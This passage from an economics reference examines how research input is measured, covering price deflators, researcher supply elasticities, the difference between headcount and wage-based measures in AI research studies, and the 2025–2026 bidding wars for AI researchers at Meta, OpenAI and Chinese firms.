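An official research price index tracks the cost of what research budgets buy, including staff. Its accuracy depends on how closely its coverage matches the field and on how it treats pay. A national index barely changes when one small field booms, as the table shows. Thomson and Jensen describe an index by Dougherty and colleagues that gives the average researcher's wage a weight of 50%, which implicitly treats all wage differences as differences in cost rather than quality. Where no research index exists, the OECD recommends the GDP price index, though it accepts that the result measures what society gives up for research and not the real quantity of research inputs. Using a GDP price index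 would therefore also overstate research input in a field where pay is rising fast.

US medical research shows how much the choice of price index can matter. Between 1998 and 2003, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main federal funder, raised its annual spending from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report that this was an increase of 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but 66% after adjusting for the Biomedical R&D Price Index, which rose about 6% more than consumer prices over those five years. Between 2004 and 2007, real NIH spending fell by 6.6% using consumer prices and by 10.9% using the biomedical index.

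Both measures of spending grew far more than the number of researchers. During the doubling, the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%, and the number of postdocs in biology (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) rose by 18%. Higher pay cannot explain all of this gap, because the NIH is not the only source of money for these people and its grants also pay for students, technicians and equipment. But the comparison shows that adjusting spending with an index designed for a particular field doesn't necessarily give anything close to a headcount.

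Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign of a matching increase in scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the extra money, or whether the papers became better. They conclude that a more gradual increase in funding would probably have produced more science, partly because expanding quickly disrupts laboratories.

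### Subsidy studies that separate pay from employment

Goolsbee inferred the effect on research from the effect on wages. A more direct method is to measure both spending and employment and compare how much each responds. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, did this for business research in a panel of OECD countries. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate changes in subsidies that were not a response to changes in research. Subsidies increased research spending by roughly 20% more than they increased research employment, which Wolff and Reinthaler interpret as evidence of higher wages for scientists.

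If all the spending went to pay, this result would imply an elasticity of about 5, with five sixths of the additional money going to additional people. Goolsbee's estimate would imply 2 to 3.3. Both figures are lower if pay is only part of the budget. For example, if pay is half the budget and spending on equipment rises in step with staff, wages must rise twice as much to produce the same gap between growth in spending and growth in employment. The implied elasticity is then 2.5 for Wolff and Reinthaler and 1 to 1.7 for Goolsbee.

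Thomson and Jensen raise two objections to Wolff and Reinthaler's study. Spending could have grown faster than employment because firms shifted money from staff to equipment, without any change in wages. The study also left out tax incentives, which governments often use in place of grants, so some of the measured effect of grants may be due to tax policy.

They avoided deflators by counting full-time-equivalent researchers in business, in 25 countries between 1980 and 2005. They found that reducing the after-tax cost of employing researchers by 10% increased their number by about 3% in the short run. Earlier studies, which deflated research spending by GDP prices or by a mix of GDP prices and general wages, found that the same change in cost raised spending by 1.5% to 3% in the short run. If much of the extra money had gone into higher pay, the number of researchers should have grown noticeably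 less than spending. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different countries and years, but it suggests that tax incentives increased the actual amount of research.

Direct government funding did less well. When it rose by 10%, the number of researchers in business rose by only 0.8%, and the effect disappeared after a year.

Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, measured the effect on pay inside individual Dutch firms between 1997 and 2004, when the Netherlands changed its tax credit for research several times. They estimated that the elasticity of researchers' pay with respect to the fraction of it covered by the credit was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. If the credit rose from 20% to 22% of the wage, a 10% increase, researchers' pay would rise by 2% at first and 2.4% eventually.

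A temporary shortage of researchers would produce the opposite pattern, with the wage effect shrinking as more people qualified. Lokshin and Mohnen instead use a wage-sharing model, in which employees get part of what their employer gains from the tax credit. Such pay is at least partly rent and need not fade with time.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides the best evidence that public money does increase research. It uses data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms, and isolates the changes in government funding that came from predicted changes in defence research. A 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Under Goolsbee's crowding-out argument, privately funded research would have fallen.

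Private spending could also have risen only because private employers were paying higher wages. An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, attributes the increase to growth in research jobs, "not just higher labor costs", on the basis of wages and employment. That wording allows for some increase in pay. The studies suggest that higher wages usually absorb less than half of an increase in research spending across a whole country, but may absorb more than half in a specialised occupation during a sudden boom.

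### Why supply takes years to respond

A doctorate in science or engineering takes four to eight years on top of a four-year first degree. A student who entered university in 1980 because physicists' pay was rising could not have finished a doctorate before the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984 ended. In the first few years after spending rises, a field can grow only by recruiting people who already have most of the necessary skills, from neighbouring occupations or from abroad.

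Romer argues that American universities made the delay worse. Students can't respond to salaries they don't know about, and none of the 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering that an assistant contacted supplied the distribution of their graduates' pay, while seven of ten business schools included it in their application packets. Universities also had little reason to move staff and money towards subjects in demand. About 9% of white students entered university planning to major in engineering, but only 5% of white graduates had done so. American universities awarded about as many first degrees in computer science in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, despite the spread of personal computers and the internet.

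Foreign students responded more strongly than US citizens. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and about 19,000 in 1995. US citizens accounted for about 2,000 of the increase and non-citizens for 4,500. Much of the growth in postdocs during the NIH boom also came from people born abroad, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. Immigration rules therefore affect the short-run elasticity, so an estimate from one country may not apply to another or to the world as a whole.

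Over a longer period, higher pay can attract students and universities have time to expand, so the elasticity should rise. Suppose the wage bill doubles and stays at its new level, and the elasticity is 0.5 for the first few years and eventually reaches 2. The number of researchers first rises from 100 to 126 and then to 159. Pay first rises by 59%, then falls to 26% above its starting level.

Dividing this wage bill by a constant graduate wage gives 200 effective researchers in both periods. The measure overstates the growth of research input during the boom and then misses all of the later growth. As a result, research productivity will seem to fall sharply in the first period and to do better than it has in the second. The timing matters much less over several decades, as in the semiconductor calculation, but a study of AI since 2025 falls almost entirely within the first period.

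Supply may also fall short of its long-run level if people expect the money to run out. The NIH budget grew by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, before adjusting for inflation, so researchers who had trained during the boom faced strong competition for few permanent posts. Freeman and Van Reenen think such career problems are likely to deter many young people from science.

### An assumed elasticity for AI

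Some forecasts of AI progress include a wage effect in their equations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measures research input by inflation-adjusted spending rather than by number of researchers. Epoch AI assumes that a 1% increase in spending produces about 0.35% more research labour. The 0.35 is e/(1+e), where e is the supply elasticity, so e is about 0.54, close to the 0.5 in the examples above. Under this assumption, doubling spending buys 27% more labour, and increasing it tenfold buys 2.2 times as much.

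Epoch AI combines this with an estimate by Erdil and colleagues, based on the chess program Stockfish, of about 0.4 for λ, the power of research labour in the idea production function. The exponent on spending is therefore 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, where 0.4 reflects the diminishing returns to adding researchers and 0.35 reflects the rising cost of hiring them. With this exponent, doubling spending speeds up algorithmic progress by 10%, compared with 32% if research labour grew in proportion to spending.

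Epoch AI considers a wide range for the share, from 0.25 to 1, and cites no source for its central value of 0.35. That is well below the two thirds to five sixths, approximately, that the results of Goolsbee and of Wolff and Reinthaler imply when all spending is pay. It is closer to the rough division for physicists in the early 1980s, when a little over 40% of the increase in spending would have gone to adding people. For a small field in the middle of a hiring boom, 0.35 is a defensible guess. It is probably too low for a forecast covering decades, because the model keeps the share constant however long people have had to retrain. If the supply elasticity eventually reached 2, the share would be two thirds, and doubling research spending would speed up progress by 20%, twice the effect in GATE.

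The fixed share also causes errors when general wages grow. If all wages doubled after inflation while the number of AI researchers stayed the same, real spending on their pay would double, and the formula would wrongly show 27% more research labour. Dividing spending by general wages before applying the share would remove this error.

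## Machine learning studies that count people

Epoch AI's model needs a wage effect because it starts from spending. Studies that count people don't need one, since a researcher whose pay doubles is still one researcher, but they have to assume that the average person they count contributes the same amount of research each year. Studies of machine learning have counted paper authors, workers in computing occupations and employees of AI companies. However, pay matters again when a study combines people with computing power.

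### Authors of papers

In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, measured research effort by the number of different people who published papers on a topic. Besiroglu measured progress by performance on 93 benchmarks (standard tests, such as classifying a fixed set of images). In computer vision, which accounts for 56 of the benchmarks, Clancy reports that effort rose about tenfold while progress did not speed up. If progress was steady, research productivity fell by about 90%. Besiroglu found the same pattern in natural language processing and in machine learning on graphs.

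Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, so some of the apparent decline may come from programs approaching the maximum score. But a count of authors leaves out the computing power they used for experiments. If that grew faster than the number of authors, total research input rose more than tenfold and productivity fell further.

The thesis also relies on authors being interchangeable, which *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) gives reason to doubt. It covers 157,856 people who posted AI preprints (papers released before peer review) on a large online archive between 1993 and 2019. All but 1,498 of them first posted in 2000 or later, and in every year from 2001 to 2019 these newcomers produced fewer preprints per person than the established authors did. The established authors still publishing were probably unusually committed, and a preprint is a crude unit of research,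 but the average author evidently changed as the field grew.

Suppose a field begins with 100 authors and gains 900 newcomers who are half as productive. The number of authors rises tenfold, but research input rises only 5.5-fold. If progress stays steady, research productivity falls by 82%, rather than the 90% implied by counting authors. It would stay constant only if the newcomers contributed nothing, so weaker recruits alone are unlikely to explain Besiroglu's result.

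Erdil and colleagues also counted authors, but measured progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given result fell. In computer vision, the computing power needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Their central estimate of β, the rate at which progress gets harder, was about 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage progress a given number of authors can make. Research productivity therefore fell on this measure too, although the estimate of β is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 4.1.

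Erdil and colleagues estimated that each 1% growth in research input to computer vision eventually raises efficiency by 1.44%. This return depends heavily on whom they counted. They included only authors of papers that a database had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Few people worked in this combination of fields in 2012, so the count started from a very small base. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth in the number of authors gives almost the same return, 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew by roughly 90% a year. A broader group that grew half as fast would have given a return of about 2.9. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures can grow much faster than broad ones in a new field, and say that they lacked the data to choose between the two.

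Epoch AI used a count of authors to estimate spending. It started from a report of around 20,000 authors of machine learning papers in 2019, assumed that there were now 50,000 AI researchers, and multiplied by $100,000 per researcher to get $5 billion a year. It lists a starting value of $10 billion, but also considers figures five times higher and lower. The calculation assumes the same wage for everyone, so it doesn't reflect researchers' actual pay or skill.

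### Computing workers and computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include computers as well as people:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is AI output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people and A is productivity. For L, the study uses the number of Americans whose occupation in census data is computer systems analyst or computer scientist. For K, it divides American investment in computers by the price of computing speed, then adds up the results over the years, allowing for depreciation.

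They test the equation on several measures of output, including AI papers and patents per year, the ratings of chess programs, and benchmark scores for language and image classification. They also build an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

In a competitive industry described by this kind of equation, the exponent on labour equals labour's share of income. Douglas and Verstyuk set it at 0.8 because employee compensation made up about 80% of the value added by American scientific research and development firms in 2017. They count people without using wages, but the weight they give people relative to machines depends on pay data.

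Computing power doubled roughly every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this 5:1 ratio of doubling times by the exponent of 0.2 on computing power, K. If K doubles every two years, K^0.2 doubles every ten.

This explanation is exact only if the number of people stays constant. If that number grows by 3% a year, output doubles about every 7.4 years. Employment in these occupations grew faster than overall American employment, though much more slowly after 2000 than before. The equation's predictions do seem to grow too fast for papers and patents, which are mostly above the predictions in the early years and usually below them in the last decade.

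It grows too slowly to match progress on benchmarks, which improved fast enough to double every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power has risen, although they assume it is constant. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

The same problem affects their count of people. Most systems analysts don't do AI research, so counting all of them as a stand-in for AI researchers works only if the share who do AI research stays constant. If AI's share of computing power rose sixfold, as Nvidia's share did, the equation would understate output by a factor of 1.4. If the share of computing workers who do AI research rose sixfold, the factor would be 4.2, because the exponent on people is much larger.

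A more basic difficulty is that the equation relates research input to the *level* of benchmark performance. If a field kept the same staff and computers, the equation would predict the same chess rating every year, whereas in an idea production function, constant research input produces continuing progress. Douglas and Verstyuk notice a related problem. When inputs fall, they have to assume that productivity rose, because otherwise the equation would imply that technology went backwards. Their results help show the relative importance of people and computers, but they can't show whether AI ideas are getting harder to find.

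### The assumption of a constant pay premium

Douglas and Verstyuk accept that some researchers are much more productive than others, but they leave skill out of L and treat its effect as a constant multiplier. They support this with census data on pay from 1970 to 2022. Workers in the computing occupation they use earned more on average than workers in the economy as a whole, and this premium was very stable. They reason that in a competitive market the premium reflects computing workers' extra skill, so a stable premium suggests that their relative skill was stable too.

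If researchers' wage premium is constant, a wage bill divided by the general wage grows at the same rate as headcount, so the choice between headcount and wage-deflated spending would also not affect the measured growth of research input.

A constant premium doesn't by itself show that the skill of computing workers stayed the same. If workers in general become more skilled and the premium doesn't change, computing workers have probably improved too, which a headcount misses. The premium could also stay constant because the average computing worker became less skilled while the price of a given level of skill rose. Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning holds only if both the skill of the average worker and the relative price of skill are stable.

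The pay data end in 2022, so they don't cover the rise in AI researchers' pay since 2025. In the imaginary laboratory at the start of this reference, average pay rose from 3 times the graduate wage to 8.6 times. If the whole increase reflected skill, leaving skill out of L would make the equation understate output by a factor of 2.3. If it reflected only competition for the same people, headcount would still be correct. We can't tell from the higher premium which is true, but it means Douglas and Verstyuk's reason for ignoring skill no longer applies to these researchers.

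An average for a large occupation could easily hide the change. Suppose a million computing workers earn an average of $100,000, and the 10,000 AI researchers among them see their pay rise from $300,000 to $900,000. The occupation's average rises by only 6%. A future census could therefore show a nearly stable premium for computing workers even though AI researchers' pay had tripled.

The weight of 0.8 is also doubtful for AI companies, which spend far more on computing than most research firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With an exponent of one third on people and two thirds on computing power, output would double every three years if staff stayed constant. That is close to the observed rate for benchmarks, although this could be a coincidence.

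### Staff at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI companies directly. They asked whether AI systems that could do researchers' work would rapidly improve AI algorithms without more computing hardware, or whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold them back. The answer depends partly on how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power.

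Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. They assume that the ratio of research staff to other staff stayed constant.

Where they could, they calculated average pay from company accounts by dividing total staff costs by headcount. They did this for DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. These 13 company-years are about half of their sample. For the rest, including every year for Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated the salary of a mid-level researcher from job advertisements, news reports, visa records and websites where employees report their pay.

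One method gives the average cost of all employees, and the other gives the pay of a particular kind of researcher. Whitfill and Wu allow for permanent differences between companies, but this doesn't correct for a change of method within one company, such as the change for OpenAI after 2018.

They also assumed that salary is 40% of total pay, with the rest coming from bonuses and shares. The exact percentage doesn't affect their results as long as it is constant. But if a researcher's salary stays at $300,000 while larger share awards raise total pay from $750,000 to $1.5 million, their method would show no increase in pay. If companies compete for researchers mainly with shares, this is a serious weakness for any attempt to extend the data past 2024.

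### How pay enters the estimate

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from companies' choices. Let K be research compute, H headcount, w pay per person and r the rental price of a unit of compute. A company that minimises its costs will choose:

K/H = constant × (w/r)^σ

Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is zero, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. If σ is 1, it doubles that amount. If σ is above 1, it more than doubles that amount, so researchers' share of its research budget falls.

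Whitfill and Wu used this equation to estimate σ at 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had responded by using much more of it per person. A σ of 2.58 means that when the price of researchers relative to compute doubles, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher.

Their alternative specification assumes that useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions.

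The two values of σ have very different implications for headcount as a measure of research input. Suppose a company doubles its researchers but keeps its compute constant, and that researchers and compute each made up half of its research costs beforehand. If σ is 2.58, research input rises by only 47%. If σ is zero and the number of experiments stays the same, research input doesn't rise at all.

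Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

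The constant ratio also leaves very little information in the alternative specification. Research compute is always a third of training compute, which the regression already controls for, so the regression can only test whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive. Instead, a doubling of researchers' relative price went with about 7% more staff. This could mean that researchers are irreplaceable, but a growing company might also have hired at the same pace for many other reasons.

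Whitfill and Wu tried several variations:

| Data or method | σ, people and compute | σ, people and frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row contradicts this. Its estimate is 0.89, and an estimate below 1 means that a shortage of one input limits progress from the other, rather than the two replacing each other easily. The DeepMind estimate, which uses the best pay data, is close to the main one, so compute prices seem to add more uncertainty than pay does. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.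 It suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would not require any pay data.

### Treating all pay as price

Whitfill and Wu list uniform labour among their simplifying assumptions. They had little choice, because they have only one headcount and one pay figure for each company in each year, and these can't be used to separate skill from price. They use headcount as the quantity of labour and treat all pay as its price. When a company's average pay doubles, they conclude that the same labour costs twice as much.

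Wage-deflated spending does the opposite, treating any rise in pay relative to the general wage as extra labour.

The error from ignoring skill can be worked out for Whitfill and Wu's equation. Let h be researchers' average skill. The true quantity of labour is h × H, and its price per unit of skill is w/h. Putting these into the equation gives:

K/H = constant × (w/r)^σ × h^(1−σ)

If skill tends to rise with relative pay, leaving out the last term biases the estimate of σ towards 1. For instance, if skill rises by 0.5% for every 1% increase in w/r, the estimate will be 2 when the true value is 3, and 0.5 when the true value is zero. Ignoring skill would therefore bring the two specifications' estimates closer together, so it can't explain why they disagree so much.

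This error is probably small for 2014 to 2024, when most of the change in w/r came from cheaper compute. It could be much larger in data from 2025 onwards, when changes in pay account for more of the movement.

### What headcount gains and loses

The main advantage of headcount is that it doesn't require a deflator, which could be wrong. Researchers can compare DeepSeek with OpenAI, for instance, without deciding how to convert Chinese salaries into American ones. Headcounts are also often easier to find. For example, Anthropic's staff numbers were available for years in which Whitfill and Wu had to guess its pay.

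Including non-research staff is a serious drawback when studying young companies, because a laboratory that starts selling products needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. If a laboratory grows from 100 employees, 90 of them researchers, to 2,500 employees, 1,000 of them researchers, its headcount rises 25-fold but its research staff only 11-fold. If its technology improves at a constant rate, its research productivity falls by 96% when calculated from total headcount and by 91% when calculated from researchers alone. Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI from its early years as a nonprofit to its growth into a large consumer business, so their assumption of a constant ratio is hard to believe.

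A headcount also doesn't reflect changes in hours or skill. For example, a count of authors treats part-time researchers as full-time. Correcting for skill requires estimating how much more a senior or exceptional researcher contributes, and such estimates usually rely on pay.

Headcount also excludes research by AI systems. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025 and consider 2024 a borderline case. A company that now gives more of its research to AI agents could make faster progress with the same staff. On a headcount measure, its human researchers would appear to have become more productive, even if much of the extra work came from computing power the company paid for.

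Erdil and colleagues think that checking whether headcount or spending better predicts progress usually won't settle which one to use. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, they found a correlation of 0.974 between research input and the level of technology. Because the two rise together so closely, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of research input from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They couldn't rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the chosen measure of research input had no effect on progress. AI companies offer far fewer years of data, and most of their inputs have also risen together.

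## Meta's 2025 pay offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering individual AI researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta's latest model had received a lukewarm response, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Offers this large can increase a company's research spending far more than its number of researchers, so headcount and spending divided by wages diverge.

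### The offers and Meta's replies

*Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, some with more than $100 million in the first year. Spread evenly, $300 million is $75 million a year, almost 190 times the roughly $400,000 that Lutz gives as the median annual pay of a Meta research scientist. That median may leave out shares and bonuses, which can double or triple the total. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the reports of $300 million packages false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

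Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. Meta replied that few people had received offers on that scale and that the sums weren't signing bonuses. Bort and Temkin (2025) concluded in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* that Meta was paying researchers millions, but that nobody was getting a $100 million signing bonus. They relied on a leak from a Meta staff meeting and on a researcher who had moved to Meta. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, called the story that they had received $100 million bonuses "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

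Meta first offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a start-up, about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Deitke turned it down. Zuckerberg then doubled the offer to $250 million, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, and Deitke accepted, according to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*, which cites a New York Times report.

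The largest and most doubtful figure is for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. According to the Journal, as quoted by Boss Hunting, the package would have reached that value only with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on a rising share price. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* says that nobody outside knows what Meta paid, and that Tulloch reportedly left in September 2026.

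### Rivals and China

OpenAI responded quickly. Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, quotes a memo in which its chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the departures to a burglary and promised to keep staff by "recalibrating comp". In August, some OpenAI employees received bonuses worth millions, according to Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that by early 2026, OpenAI had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner.

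Other companies were also recruiting from one another, which did not increase the number of researchers in the field. Microsoft hired at least 24 people from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen from Meta.

Pay also rose steeply in China, and not only for top researchers. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 report, the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) says a handful of people in each company's model team have packages of 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or more. Another 10 to 20 people at each large company are on more than 10 million yuan, and most front-line researchers earn 2 to 3 million. One front-line researcher told the site that an ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from about 1 million the year before.

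Competition for existing staff drove some of this increase. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a large Chinese technology company offered core engineers at leading AI start-ups three times their salaries, and that the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. By the end of 2026, recruiters thought that an offer below 20 million yuan would no longer tempt a senior researcher at DeepSeek. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team over the year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

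### Ten expensive hires

A hypothetical laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each. It then hires ten more at $60 million a year each, slightly less than the $62.5 million a year that Deitke's package averages.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
| Wage bill | $1 billion | $1.6 billion | +60% |
| Mean pay | $1 million | $1.58 million | +58% |
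| Median pay | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| Wage bill ÷ mean pay | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
| Wage bill ÷ median pay | 1,000 | 1,600 | +60% |

Dividing research spending by mean pay always gives the headcount. Dividing by median pay counts each recruit as 60 ordinary researchers. Dividing by the general graduate wage would also show a 60% increase if that wage hadn't changed.

The true amount of research labour is 1,000 + 10k, where k is the number of ordinary researchers whose work equals that of one recruit. The total is 1,010 if k is 1 and 1,100 if k is 10, and it reaches 1,600 only if k is 60. We can't work out k from the pay figures unless we assume that pay is proportional to research ability.

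The assumption can reverse the conclusion about productivity. If the laboratory's technology improves 10% faster after the ten recruits arrive, research productivity rises by 9% if input is measured by headcount, but falls by 31% if input is measured by the wage bill divided by median pay. If each recruit is worth ten ordinary researchers, productivity stays the same.

A few huge packages don't affect median pay, but it stops being a stable divisor once rivals bid for ordinary researchers too, as they have in China. Suppose the laboratory has to double the pay of its original 1,000 researchers to keep them. Its wage bill rises to $2.6 billion and its median pay to $2 million. Dividing the wage bill by median pay now gives an input of 1,300, down from 1,600, although the same 1,010 people still work there. Dividing by an unchanged graduate wage would instead show 2.6 times the original input.

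### Superstars

One explanation for such pay is that the best researchers are worth it to their employers. The economist Sherwin Rosen proposed the standard model in a 1981 article, "The Economics of Superstars". As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* explains, Rosen observed that the top performers in many professions earn far more than the next best, even though most customers could detect only minor differences between them. This happens because a small advantage in talent is worth more when a performer can reach more people. Corak (2011), in *Inequality and Occupy Wall Street 3*, gives the example of a talented novelist, who needs no more effort to write a book for ten million readers than for ten.

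An AI researcher's work is worth more when it is applied to more computing power, much as a performer's work is worth more with a larger audience. The same work on a training method that makes computers 1% more effective is worth $100,000 to a company with $10 million of computing and $100 million to a company with $10 billion.

In a simple example, two laboratories each have $10 billion of computing and room for one of two researchers. The better researcher would make a laboratory's computing 1.1% more effective, which is worth $110 million, and the other would make it 1% more effective, which is worth $100 million. Each laboratory will therefore pay up to $10 million extra for the better one. If the weaker researcher earns $1 million, competition pushes the better one's pay up to $11 million.

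If both laboratories expand to $50 billion of computing, the gap between the two researchers is worth $50 million, so the better one earns $51 million. Their combined pay has risen from $12 million to $52 million, although neither has become more skilled or works longer hours. Dividing that pay by an unchanged graduate wage would show research input rising 4.3-fold. Since they still produce the same percentage improvements, research productivity would appear to fall by 77%.

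Pay in Rosen's model therefore follows the value of a researcher's work, but it doesn't measure research input. The better researcher's work has become five times as valuable in dollars, but the extra value comes from the additional computing. A careful study already counts computing as a separate input, so counting it through pay as well would count the same growth twice.

The model also weakens the case for using pay to compare people in the same year. In the first year of the example, the better researcher earns 11 times as much for being 10% better. Autor (2026) explains in lecture slides on superstars that when employers have to match one person to one job and can't combine several workers into a "super-worker", wages needn't be proportional to skill, and earnings can be far more unequal than ability. Ekerdt and Wu's formula, in which pay equals ability multiplied by a common wage per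 unit of ability, doesn't hold in such a market. It also isn't obvious that any number of ordinary researchers could replace a star. If they couldn't, no single value of k would be right for every project.

Shibu reports that Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is less than 0.09% of that, so Meta would recover the money if Deitke made the whole investment 0.1% more effective. Only part of this infrastructure serves AI research, so the improvement would probably have to be larger. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $130 to $145 billion for 2026. If the share that benefits from research stayed the same, the same improvement would be worth about twice as much as a year earlier, and on Rosen's account the premium for top researchers could also double.

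### Bidding for a rival's loss

The other explanation is that companies pay for an advantage over their rivals, whether or not it produces more research. Imagine two laboratories racing to release a product, with $1 billion for the winner. The one that employs a certain researcher has a 55% chance of winning, and the other has a 45% chance. Hiring the researcher instead of losing them to the rival raises a laboratory's chance by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 million. Both will bid up to that amount, even if the researcher would bring the product forward by only a day. If the prize were $2 billion, they would bid up to $200 million.

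Similarly, The Independent argued in Tulloch's case that even if the right person costs more than a billion dollars, at least no other company can have them. Chinese companies seem to follow the same logic. An employee of a large technology company told 华尔街见闻 that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and tried to recruit each of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to found their own start-ups and offered to help them find investors. Helping a rival's staff leave for start-ups doesn't add to the company's own research, so this is good evidence of a purely competitive motive, although it comes from a single anonymous source.

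Companies also bid for researchers who know a competitor's methods. Chinese researchers call this "buying recipes". A recipe includes the size of a model, the mix of data and the order of training, much of which people learn only through failed experiments. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so someone who already knows what fails can save an employer several times their salary. According to the report, Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 for a package of more than 10 million yuan, helped ByteDance make rapid progress on models that handle images and video.

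Whether such a payment buys research input depends on whose progress we are measuring. ByteDance's payment to Zhou was useful to the company because its technology improved. But if Alibaba already knew the methods, the transfer gave the field no new ideas, and a study of the whole field would overstate research input if it counted the full payment.

A famous recruit can also benefit a company in ways other than doing research. A former head of recruitment for Google DeepMind in North America told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a big name attracts other talented people, as a star quarterback does for a football team. The company gains from this, but many of the people it attracts would otherwise have done research for a competitor.

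On either explanation, most of a superstar's pay is economic rent, since few researchers earning $60 million a year would leave AI if they earned $10 million instead. On Rosen's account, the employer gets better use of its computers in return, while in the race explanation it mainly gets a better chance of beating a rival.

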